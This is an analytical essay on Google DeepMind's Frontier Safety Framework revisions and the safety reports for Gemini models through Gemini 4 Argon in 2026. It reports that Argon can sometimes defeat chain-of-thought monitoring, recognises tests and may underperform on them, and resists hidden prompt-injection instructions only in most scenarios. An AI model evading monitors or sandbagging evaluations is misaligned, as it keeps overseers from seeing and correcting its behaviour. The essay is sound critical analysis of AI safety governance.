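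### Safeguards and outside assessments

Because the cyber alert has been continuously in force, the mitigations matter a good deal. Google DeepMind said Gemini 3 Pro should refuse concrete help with an attack, but may analyse published exploits, discuss defensive programming and answer general questions about hacking if the answers are easy to find elsewhere. It judged that the cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed".

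Google DeepMind gave no measurements to support that judgement. Its red teams try to get around the safeguards, but it did not report how often they succeed. In the model card, it listed vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of Gemini 3 Pro's main risks, and said this had improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but was still an open research problem.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked the released Gemini 3 Pro first on nearly all general capability benchmarks, but behind other frontier systems in safety. In a comment that thezvi quoted, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, wrote that it did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on measures including jailbreaks and help with bioweapons. These safety comparisons count against relying on the model's safeguards, but they cannot show whether it reached a CCL, because they measure how it behaves and not the most it could do. Google DeepMind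 called Gemini 3 Pro its "most secure model yet".

The broadest outside reviews of the industry came too early to cover either model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C− for risk assessment, and a reviewer had very low confidence that developers were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. The winter edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), used evidence only up to 8 November, just before the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

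thezvi examined the Gemini 3 Pro report more closely than either index could. He did not believe that the model posed a frontier safety problem, and he did not call its release a mistake. His main objection was that Google withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He could therefore accept Google DeepMind's overall conclusion while finding its published evidence inadequate, and on the cyber CCL in particular that is a reasonable position.

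## Version 3.1: new lower thresholds and a changed rule for alerts, April 2026

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026, about two months after the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then, four leading Gemini models in a row had reached the cyber alert threshold without reaching the CCL.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added lower levels beneath some of its CBRN, cyber, manipulation and AI research CCLs, raised the recommended security and rewrote what it may do after an alert. It left the definitions of those CCLs as they were in September 2025. The added levels and higher security make the framework stricter. The new alert rule lets the company respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold.

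### A lower level for CBRN harm

Tracked capability levels (TCLs) cover significant harm that falls short of severe. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm".

Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could release a model below every CCL without further argument about severe risk. A model at the CBRN TCL now needs safeguards and a residual risk assessment, a judgement of how much danger remains with those safeguards in place. An internal body at Google has to accept that assessment before an external release. The model doesn't need a safety case, and Google DeepMind recommends no security level for it.

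The new level may recover some of what the CBRN definition lost in September 2025. Suppose severe harm begins at 1,000 deaths (an invented figure) and a model greatly increases the chance of attacks that could kill 50 people. Version 3.1 has a level for such a model, which version 3.0 lacked. But the new level doesn't clearly cover a model that adds a very small chance of an attack killing 10,000 people. The TCL's wording excludes attacks that severe, and the added chance may be too small for the CCL.

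Cyber has no TCL, although it is the area where Gemini models had been setting off alerts for a year. The ability to automate inexpensive break-ins at thousands of small firms would be a natural candidate for one. Google DeepMind wrote that it may add TCLs for other risks as its analysis develops, but did not explain why it started with CBRN.

### Stronger security for the misuse levels

For models that reach the CBRN, cyber or manipulation CCL, Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+" instead of level 2. The new level builds on level 2 of the RAND scale by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Example measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that watch for insider threats, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. The new level also covers people altering a model's weights, whereas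 version 3.0 covered only theft.

This improves the written framework, but it had no immediate effect on any released Gemini model because Google DeepMind had not found any of them to be at a CCL. The company can still accept weaker protection if it judges that protection adequate.

Google DeepMind's reasoning for the recommendation barely changed. In both versions, it argues that stricter security for cyber is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation may limit the damage from a theft. It used this argument to recommend level 2 in September, then repeated the same sentences to recommend level 2+ in April. It did not explain why it had changed its mind about insiders.

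### The misalignment level becomes a tracked level

Version 3.0 had two exploratory levels for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind called the section on these levels "illustrative only" and attached no conditions for release.

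In version 3.1, this level became the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. The definition is the same except that the model must now "discover" details of its setting rather than "work out" those details. Google DeepMind has new duties at this level. It will periodically assess the remaining risk from such a model, including from high-risk uses inside Google, and will add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

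The new level carries duties, which makes it more useful than the old, illustrative one. But the old level was, at least in name, a critical one, and the company now classes the same ability as a source of significant rather than severe harm. The change also removed the alert threshold for misalignment, which had served as an early warning, because version 3.1 provides for alert thresholds only below CCLs and the new level is a TCL. In February, Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below that threshold.

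Version 3.1 removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which described a model that might undermine human control even while people or software monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind had listed no safeguard for such a model, only ongoing research. The higher levels in the merged risk area are now the two AI research CCLs, which measure how far a model speeds up or automates research. A model could become very good at hiding its intentions without reaching either CCL. It would then be at the TCL, where the framework's example of an additional safeguard is monitoring the model's reasoning, which a Level 2 model could defeat.

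### Changes to testing and release

Several smaller edits affect when Google DeepMind tests a model and what it must establish before a release, and some of them tighten the rules. The company now assesses a new frontier model "prior to" its first external deployment, where version 3.0 called for an assessment "for" that deployment. This clarification is useful after the late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.1 also removes "for example" from the phrase "if, for example", which introduced the conditions for accepting a model at a CCL and made them look like illustrations.

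Other edits give the company more room:

- Under version 3.0, a later version of a model needed a new assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google DeepMind must now also believe that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
- The exemption for releases to a few trusted testers is new.
- The company may wait until a model reaches a CCL or TCL before deciding which specific mitigations to use, because it can't always anticipate what future models will need.
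- It promises to review the framework every year, where it had promised to update it.

The freedom to choose mitigations late is in tension with the purpose of the safety buffer, which is to have them ready in time. That freedom reflects the difficulty of planning for unfamiliar models, but it makes an alert less likely to lead to a finished set of safeguards.

For AI research, the rules on internal use now apply to "high-risk" deployments instead of "large scale" ones. High-risk uses include building Google's security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is a better test, since a small team could do a lot of damage by giving a dangerous model control of a critical system.

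### The old and new alert rules

| Point | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for an alert | Early warning evaluations, or Google's own research progress for the AI research levels | "evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information" |
| Progress makes the buffer inadequate | May test more often or adjust the threshold | The same |
| A model reaches an alert threshold | Assess its distance from the CCL and its risk, then draw up a response plan | The same, though the glossary mentions only a "new" alert threshold |
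| The model is far from the CCL | If "quite distant", the plan may add capability assessments | If "distant" and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the threshold |

The wider range of evidence partly brings the rule into line with Google's practice, since the company had already relied heavily on red-teaming by experts when it announced the CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Experts can notice dangers that a fixed test misses, but it is much harder to specify in advance what a panel of experts would need to see than to write down a score before testing a model and check it afterwards.

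The rule changed more for a model that triggers an alert while still far from a critical capability level. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can respond by moving the alert threshold, whereas version 3.0 suggested examining the model more closely. It may still add tests, but the framework no longer suggests them.

The two conditions for moving the threshold are that the model's risk is acceptable and that the model is "distant" from the CCL. Version 3.1 treats the risk from any model that has reached no CCL or TCL as acceptable, so a model that has only set off an alert automatically meets the first condition. For such a model, moving the threshold depends only on whether it is "distant" from the CCL, a term Google DeepMind doesn't define.

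Version 3.1 places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than CCLs, so if a model reaches a threshold while still far from the CCL, the threshold is probably misplaced. The new rule seems intended to correct such thresholds. It doesn't specify a direction, but the natural correction is to raise the threshold, which narrows the buffer. The older rule about rapid progress would usually call for lowering the threshold.

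### When moving an alert makes sense

An alert carries little information if every new model sets it off, and the cyber alert had come close to that by February 2026. If Google DeepMind learns that a threshold is much too low, leaving it unchanged wastes attention and may lead staff to ignore the alert.

The invented cyber test from earlier shows both the benefit and the danger. Experts think a model at the CCL would score 80%, the alert is at 60%, tests are three months apart, and a new model scores 63%. If *C* is the score at the CCL, *r* the fastest plausible progress in points a month and *T* the months between tests, the highest safe alert threshold *A* is:

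*A* = *C* − *r* × *T*

Suppose trials with real users then show that even a model scoring 80% gives attackers little help, and that the CCL corresponds to 95%. If progress could reach 6 points a month, or 18 points in three months, the alert threshold can safely rise to 77%. A model scoring just below that would still be short of the CCL at the next round. A threshold of 60% would trigger alerts for many models that posed no near-term danger.

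Now suppose the experts were right the first time, but the company persuades itself that the CCL is at 95% and moves the alert to 77%. If models improve by 4 points a month, the next one scores 75% and doesn't trigger the alert. The one after that scores 87%, which is past both the alert and the true CCL, so the company gets no advance warning. The original alert would have given it six months' notice.

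The calculation is the same in both cases, but the quality of the evidence about the CCL differs, and this is where Google DeepMind's judgement is hardest to check. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, might seem far from the cyber CCL because it failed on complete attacks, or close to it because it succeeded on single steps.

The company also has an interest in judging that a model is distant, because an alert brings extra testing, work on mitigations and unwelcome attention. The people who make that judgement work for the company that wants to release the model. They may be sincere, but just after a model has reached an alert threshold is a bad time to decide that the threshold was too low.

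A good record would make it much easier to tell whether Google DeepMind moved a threshold to correct it or to excuse a model that had reached it. The company could publish the date of each move, the old and new thresholds, and its reasons. If a score would reveal too much about the test, it could give the direction and rough size of the move instead. The best reasons would come from evidence other than the result that set off the alert, such as a trial in which people with the model did no better than people without it. The company could also rerun the comparison for older models and report the old threshold alongside the new one for a year.

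Over several years, a company that was only trying to place its alerts accurately should sometimes lower them as well as raise them. If it raised an alert and a model soon reached the CCL above it, with no new warning in between, that would be strong evidence that raising the alert was a mistake.

Version 3.1 doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce when it moves a threshold, and it doesn't restore version 2.0's rule that named bodies approve the response plan. The new power to move thresholds is reasonable in principle, but the framework should have required the company to report when it uses that power.

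### What Google DeepMind announced

Version 3.1 was the first edition to list its own changes, which is welcome after the unexplained deletions in version 3.0. None of the six entries mentions the alert rule. The closest is about including "more detail on our risk management process". Flynn and colleagues' updated post introduces TCLs as a way to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", then gives the same description as that entry.

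"More detail" fairly describes much of the new text, but replacing extra assessments with the option to move the threshold changes the rule itself. The label misled at least one careful reader, Rijo, who went through the list in September 2026 and classed that entry as editorial, along with the governance description and the glossary.

A researcher at GovAI, writing in frontierrisk in a personal capacity, called version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement". The researcher praised the TCLs for managing risks before they become severe, and the stronger security for addressing insider threats. They also found the process easier to follow, and tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision not to follow OpenAI and Anthropic in writing a separate document for legal compliance.

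The researcher's criticisms were mostly about accountability. Google DeepMind may involve outsiders "as needed", but doesn't commit to when it will do so or what it will show them. In the new governance section, a single paragraph, Google says it has allocated responsibilities but not who holds them or who can block a release. The researcher also found the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL too vague, and thought it was arguably the most important TCL to get right. The vagueness dates from version 3.0, but it matters more now that reaching the level creates duties.

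The assessment doesn't discuss the new alert rule, though it correctly mentions that alert thresholds "remain in v3.1". The criticism of the governance section is especially relevant here, because an identifiable person must be accountable for a threshold that staff can move without outside review.

### Alerts for the Flash models of 2026

The Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper Gemini models, were the first test of whether the company would use its new power, before the much larger Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. Google DeepMind had usually judged Flash models by the results of a stronger model. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, relied on the company's tests of the more capable Gemini 3 Pro.

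It took a similar approach after version 3.1 came out. The table summarises what it reported on each card.

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the finding | Alert thresholds | CCLs | TCLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro results, extra cyber tests | Earlier models' cyber alert noted | Unlikely to reach any | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro results | Not mentioned | Unlikely to reach any | Not mentioned |
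| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro results, extra cyber tests | Earlier models' cyber alert noted | Unlikely to reach any | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own assessment | Reached for CBRN and cyber | None reached | None reached |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash results | Not mentioned | Unlikely to reach any | Unlikely to reach any |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card for that model, says the company did extra cyber testing because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold. The company found 3.5 Flash below the cyber CCL but did not say whether the model had reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's card for the smaller model, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), mentions no extra cyber testing.

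Neither card mentions TCLs, nor does the card for 3.6 Flash. For all three models, Google DeepMind relied on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had published before TCLs existed. The new levels therefore had no visible effect on Flash releases until August.

The reliance on Gemini 3.1 Pro was also becoming harder to justify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported that the new model showed no material increase in performance in the framework's risk areas. Yet 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the same card. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, it scored 49% to the older model's 12%. Neither benchmark measures a CCL directly, so the conclusion may be right, but such large gains in skills so close to AI research needed an explanation.

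Gemini 3.7 Flash had its own assessment. Google released the model with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, according to its *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), reports that the model reached the alert thresholds in both areas. This was the first CBRN alert since Deep Think's a year earlier. In an earlier version of the card, Google DeepMind promised a full framework report "shortly", and it later replaced that promise with a link, so the report came out after the model.

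The CBRN alert was based on red-teaming by experts, which version 3.1 now explicitly allows as evidence. The experts found a modest uplift over web searches, and some of them got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google DeepMind judged the model below the CCL because its average red-teaming scores were modest and because experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The result also shows that a model can still reach the CBRN alert under the September 2025 definition.

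Oddly, Google DeepMind ruled out the CBRN TCL for the same model "with reasonable confidence". The TCL is meant to capture risks that appear at lower capability, so a model approaching the CCL should normally have passed it. The company wrote that 3.7 Flash lacked the "actionable depth" to complete its priority scenarios, although some experts had obtained actionable information throughout both scenarios used for the CCL. The two findings are compatible if the TCL uses different scenarios, or if it depends on what a typical user could get from the model. The company doesn't explain in the card which is the case. This supports the GovAI researcher's complaint about the line between significant and severe harm.

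None of the five cards mentions a change to an alert threshold. When version 3.1 came out, the latest leading model had set off an alert only in cyber, so that was the obvious place to use the new rule. In May and July, Google DeepMind still gave the cyber alert as its reason for extra tests, and in August, 3.7 Flash reached the threshold again. If the company had raised the threshold by then, the increase was too small to prevent the alert, and outsiders could not have detected it because the threshold was never public.

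*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for the next model, relied on the 3.7 Flash results and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach any CCL or TCL. But 3.7 Flash had set off two alerts, and alerts are warnings about later models like this one. Google DeepMind wrote that its assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities in the framework's risk areas, which may well be correct for a model released so soon afterwards. The card did not mention either alert, or any extra cyber testing of the kind reported for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

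## Gemini 4 Argon: critical levels that could not be ruled out, September to October 2026

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, five months after version 3.1 of the framework. At first it gave the model only to selected cyber defenders and its own teams. It explained its safety work in a post by Dragan and Popa on 13 October, and published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) the same month. The report is 217 pages long, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro card had eight pages on severe risks.

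Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached two CCLs and one TCL. It had reached a similar conclusion only once before, about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and CBRN. It had judged every earlier leading Gemini model to be below the cyber CCL.

### What Google could not rule out

In the executive summary, which thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". "Unmitigated" here means without the model's safeguards. The table lists Google's description of each danger beside the level's definition.

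| Level | Definition in version 3.1 | Google's description for Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 (CCL) | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | "significant uplift of threat actors pursuing high-impact cyberattacks" |
| CBRN Uplift Level 1 (CCL) | Uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale | "informational uplift with severe harm potential", for biological risks |
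| Stealth and Situational Awareness (TCL) | Enough stealth and awareness that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | "undermining or evading human oversight" |

The CBRN finding covers only biological information, not chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. The information the model can provide may not be enough for an attack if the hard part is the laboratory work.

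"Approaching" is an odd word here because, taken literally, it implies that Google was unsure whether Argon was even getting close to the two CCLs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model, had already come close to both. It reached their alert thresholds in August, and version 3.1 places those thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. Google also described Argon as "a significant step up in capability" from earlier Gemini models, so it can hardly have doubted that Argon was close too.

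The finding seems to mean that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical capability levels (CCLs), but Google did not conclude that it had. This is also how thezvi reads it, describing the model as "potentially crossing key thresholds" and saying that, according to the model card, various thresholds could not be ruled out.

### The cyber and CBRN evidence

Google assessed Argon against the cyber CCL, worked to draw out the model's full ability, and had independent testers evaluate it. Most of the cyber scores Google promoted at launch were for defensive work. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, which tests a model's ability to fix security vulnerabilities. That tied it for first place with Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

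This score is weak evidence about uplift for attackers because it measures fixing vulnerabilities, not exploiting them. A test by the security company Wiz is more relevant. In that test, described in Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the model had to probe live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google's specialised security model, at mapping what an attacker could reach, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real.

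An attacker needs the same three skills, but they cover only the start of an attack. Gemini 3 Pro had already done well on single steps while failing all 13 complete attacks. The most useful measure for judging Argon against the CCL would be how many complete attacks it can now carry out, or how much faster a human attacker could carry them out with its help.

Google also said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability that earlier frontier models had missed, in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Help Net Security pointed out that Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. If Google's account is right, Argon can find at least some dangerous flaws that attackers using older models would not, though one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

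For CBRN, Google assessed the model against both the CCL and the lower TCL. It also ran fixed question sets, commissioned independent external tests and checked whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed on them. thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results.

Underperformance would matter least for the findings on cyber and biological threats, because Google already allows that the model may have reached those levels. It would matter more for harmful manipulation, the two AI research CCLs and the CBRN TCL, which are not on Google's list of levels it could not rule out. If the model held back on those tests, the results could have understated the risk.

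That list confusingly omits the CBRN TCL, since a model that may be at the CCL should normally be at the lower level too. Google may have thought listing the TCL was redundant given the more serious finding, or it may have ruled the TCL out, as it did for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

For AI research, Google relied partly on what it knew about its own work, where it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though some components were "getting automated" with people still involved. This evidence is harder for a model to distort than a test score because it comes from months of real projects. It is also directly relevant to the lower AI research CCL, which depends on actual acceleration.

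thezvi welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating. He often had no way to tell what a score meant, and thought the table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, which has little to do with the CCLs. He did not think the model was dangerous enough to raise the biggest alarms.

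### Stealth and the limits of monitoring

The third finding is harder to interpret because the definition of the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL includes Google's own uncertainty. Argon has reached this level if its stealth and situational awareness leave Google unable to rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The cyber CCL, by contrast, depends on how much harm a model would add in the world, which Google can only estimate.

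Google's wording therefore means that it could not rule out that the model was approaching a point at which Google could not rule out a loss of control. Uncertain test results may explain why a developer cannot rule out a loss of control, but the developer ought to know whether it can. For this level, saying that a model "cannot be ruled out" as having reached it is very close to saying that the model has reached it.

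Version 3.1's example of an extra safeguard for this TCL is monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Google called this one of its most effective techniques and also uses a second set of monitors for the model's actions. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has an incentive to. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

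Suppose the reasoning monitor misses 10% of dangerous attempts and the action monitor misses 30% (both invented figures). If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss an attempt is:

0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

If the model conceals its reasoning completely, only the action monitor is left, and the chance rises tenfold, to 30%. The loss of performance on hard tasks offers some protection, since serious sabotage would probably be hard. It offers less protection against easy sabotage, such as leaving a known weakness in code.

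Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which Google DeepMind removed in April, covered abilities such as defeating this kind of monitoring. Argon could sometimes defeat the monitor, but this doesn't show that it would have reached Level 2, which also required a real threat to control. Still, six months after the removal, the framework had no misalignment level above the one Argon may have reached.

Google tries to keep the monitoring useful by not training its models directly against the monitors. A model that lost reward whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Google also urged other developers to keep their models' reasoning readable.

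The stealth TCL also matters for Google's own use of the model, because version 3.1 requires internal approval before "high-risk" internal deployments of a model at this level. By the day of the announcement, Argon agents had already changed how Google's data centres use memory, freeing more than 300 tebibytes. Other agents were rewriting over 800,000 lines of code for the core of Fuchsia, one of Google's operating systems, though Help Net Security reported that the work was still going through audits and human review.

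At least some of this work could reasonably be called high-risk, because a flaw slipped into the core of an operating system could affect everything that runs on it. Audits and review are good protection against that. If Google classed the work as high-risk, its reviewers should have accepted the remaining risk before the agents started, some time before the finding on stealth became public. Google has given no date for such a decision.

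### Which duties follow from "cannot rule out"

Under version 3.1, an assessment has only two possible outcomes. It indicates either that a model has reached a CCL or TCL, which brings conditions for its release, or that it hasn't. The framework uses the phrase "cannot rule out" only in its definition of the stealth TCL.

The text still implies fairly clearly that Argon had to meet all the conditions for external release of a model at a critical level. A model is exempt from those conditions only if Google finds that it is below every level, and Google couldn't make that finding for Argon. Google DeepMind's account of "cannot rule out" as a safety margin supports this reading, as does the safety case it prepared for Deep Think in 2025.

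"Indicates" could be read weakly, so that an assessment can indicate that a model is probably below a level without ruling out that it has reached it. Under that reading, Google could release a model with a 40% chance of being at the cyber CCL without a safety case, and the margin would not protect anyone.

In the invented cyber test from earlier, suppose experts know only that the CCL corresponds to a score somewhere between 70% and 90%. A model that scores 65% is below the level and one that scores 95% has reached it, but nobody can say whether a model that scores 80% has. The less the company knows about where the level lies, the wider this uncertain range becomes. If the full duties apply throughout the range, the company has to be more careful when it knows less. Otherwise, knowing less reduces what it has to do, and several generations of models could pass through the range without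 anyone declaring the CCL reached.

Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only when it assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated risk, so a finding that it "cannot rule out" a CCL probably doesn't qualify. Google made no such assessment of Argon, and it says it has added mitigations. The American government may have seen the model anyway. When Google announced Argon, it said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*.

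### Argon against the rules of version 3.1

The table lists the duties, assuming that all of them apply. "Shown" means Google published the work, and "claimed" means Google says it did the work. "Not disclosed" means neither Google's summary of its findings nor the outline of its report identifies the step.

| Duty | Applies at | Status for Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how close the model is to the CCL | Alert | Shown for cyber and CBRN |
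| Draw up and apply a response plan | Alert | Claimed: Google says it added mitigations in response to the new capabilities |
| Test the safeguards against misuse | Misuse TCL or CCL | Shown for cyber and CBRN |
| Assess the remaining risk of misalignment, including from internal use | Stealth TCL | Shown, as an assessment of loss-of-control risks |
| Support the release with a safety case | CCL | Not disclosed |
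| Protect the weights at level 2+, or judge the protection adequate | Misuse CCL | Not disclosed |
| Get internal approval before external release | TCL or CCL | Not disclosed |

Google did best on the duties that involve testing. It tested its misuse safeguards for coverage, which is whether they recognise the full range of dangerous requests, and for adversarial robustness, which is whether they hold up when someone tries to get around them. Safeguards need both, because a filter that nobody can trick is of little use if it ignores half of the dangerous topics.

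These tests could supply much of the evidence for a safety case. Version 3.1 doesn't require Google to publish its safety cases, so an unpublished one may well exist for Argon. But Google disclosed that it had prepared one for Deep Think, and it could easily have included a similar sentence about Argon.

The more worrying gap in the report is the security of the weights. The mitigations chapter covers training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of misaligned behaviour and access for trusted users, but it has no heading on theft of the model. Google may already meet level 2+, and its security is probably better than most companies'. But this was the first time the stronger recommendation of April 2026 could have applied to a leading Gemini model, and outsiders should be able to learn whether Google followed it.

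It is also unclear whether anyone accepted the remaining risk under the framework. Google wrote on the model card that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". thezvi argues that developers increasingly run many tests and then form an overall judgement, which works if they have a strong safety culture and fails completely if they are only performing for the public. He thinks the three main developers' decisions have been reasonable so far, but that none of them will commit to anything.

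### From trusted defenders to paying customers

Google first released Argon outside the company to members of the Fairwind Program, its scheme for trusted cyber defenders. It said it would give them and its own teams a version "without cyber guardrails" so that they could use all of the model's abilities to defend systems.

Version 3.1 allows this in principle. It lists user verification as a possible safeguard, and Google DeepMind considers the scope of a release when judging the remaining risk. The company can also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, but only if its reviewers, supported by a safety case, would accept the risk even from a model at a CCL. It is unclear whether Google used this exemption. It released Argon to the defenders 13 days before it explained its safety findings, but it may already have finished the tests when it released the model.

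Some invented numbers show why it makes sense to start with defenders. If *N* people have access, a share *m* of them would misuse the model and the safeguards stop a share *b* of those, the number who succeed is:

*N* × *m* × (1 − *b*)

Suppose 500 vetted defenders have the unrestricted version, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it. The expected number of successful misusers is 0.005. Now suppose 5 million paying customers get the restricted version and 1 in 10,000 of them wants to misuse it. That makes 500 people, and if the safeguards stop 99% of them, 5 succeed. To match the first release's risk, the safeguards would have to stop 99.999%.

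An argument that justifies releasing the model to defenders is therefore far from sufficient for releasing it to the public. Version 3.1 requires approval for external deployments in general but does not specify whether each expansion of access needs a new decision. It should require one each time, because safety depends on the choice of users in the first stage and on the safeguards in the next.

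In the first stage, someone could steal a defender's account, or attackers could hide instructions in text the model reads while scanning hostile systems. Argon resisted such instructions "in most test scenarios", and thezvi calls its resistance world class, but the remaining failures matter more in a version without cyber guardrails. Version 3.1 of the framework treats background checks and access restrictions as sufficient protection against misuse by Google's own employees, even for a model at a misuse CCL.

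Google said it would next give access to paid API customers, who use the model through their own software, and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. It was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from the early testers. In an undated post, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that Argon had become available that day through the Gemini API and to customers on a $100-a-month plan. He wrote the post before 1 December, when Google was due to double the price, and most likely in mid-October, since Google DeepMind lists the model card as updated on 13 October.

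By the end of November, anyone willing to pay could use Argon. Google also planned to add it to the Gemini app, its business products and AI Mode in Google Search. It isn't clear whether people on free plans had access by December. By then, Argon was also becoming less prominent in Google's marketing. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, another model in the same series, it left Argon out of the chart of its line-up, and Willison joked that the announcement "pretends that Argon doesn't exist".

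### Whether the rules changed before the wider release

Google assessed Argon against levels that version 3.1 of the framework had defined in April. There is no sign that it changed a definition or requirement between its finding and the wider release, and no newer version of the framework is known from those weeks. This is the clearest case on the timeline of Google applying rules it had published well before the model came out.

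The executive summary's descriptions of the critical levels differ slightly from the framework's definitions. For cyber, Google wrote "significant uplift", while the framework's definition uses "sufficient uplift" and includes a condition about severe harm. This looks like ordinary summarising, and would matter only if the specialists had judged the model by the looser wording.

Google did change the safeguards, and on 30 September it was still strengthening them against cyber and CBRN misuse. This suggests that it already knew, or at least suspected, what it would report two weeks later. It held back the wider release during this work, which is close to what it had promised in version 1.0 of the framework, although version 3.1 no longer mentions a hold. Google could also have moved the unpublished alert thresholds during this time, but that would not have affected Argon's release, which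 depended on the CCLs and the TCL.

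## Why the revisions came when they did, and how to judge them

Google DeepMind revised the framework three times in under 15 months, and the timing has at least four possible explanations. The company may have been reacting to models nearing the thresholds, keeping to its own yearly schedule, preparing for new rules in Europe and California, or fixing problems it found while using the framework. More than one of these can be true, and a revision's date may have a different cause from its wording.

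### What the dates show

The table sets each revision beside the nearest alert and legal dates. SB 53 is California's law on the safety of advanced AI models.

| Version | Published | Days since the previous version | Latest public alert before it | Nearest legal dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | None | Final EU Code of Practice, 156 days later |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | CBRN, 52 days earlier | EU rules begin to apply, 51 days earlier |
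| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Cyber, about two months earlier | SB 53 takes effect, 106 days earlier; EU fines begin, 107 days later |

The yearly schedule explains the least about when the revisions came. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised to update the framework at least once a year, which gave it until September 2026, and it published version 3.1 five months before that. All three gaps between versions are well short of a year, and each is shorter than the one before. The promise sets only a latest date for a revision, so it can't explain why one came early.

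Version 3.0 came 52 days after an alert, which is weaker evidence than it looks that Google was reacting to its models. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Google reported about every three months that a leading model had reached an alert threshold. If alerts come 90 days apart, a date picked at random has a 58% chance (52 in 90) of falling within 52 days after one. Version 3.0 would therefore probably have come this soon after an alert whatever its cause.

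The dates also don't show whether the alert or the law prompted a revision, because Google announced the Deep Think alert on 1 August 2025 and the EU's rules began to apply the next day. The wording of the revisions is better evidence of what prompted them.

### The EU's rules on changing a framework

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The code came out on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google as a signatory.

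Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the EU's AI code of practice, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company warned that slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

The safety chapter of the code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), contains several commitments about changing a framework:

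- The developer assesses its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It does so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become or will become inadequate. A material change in a model's capabilities can be such a ground.
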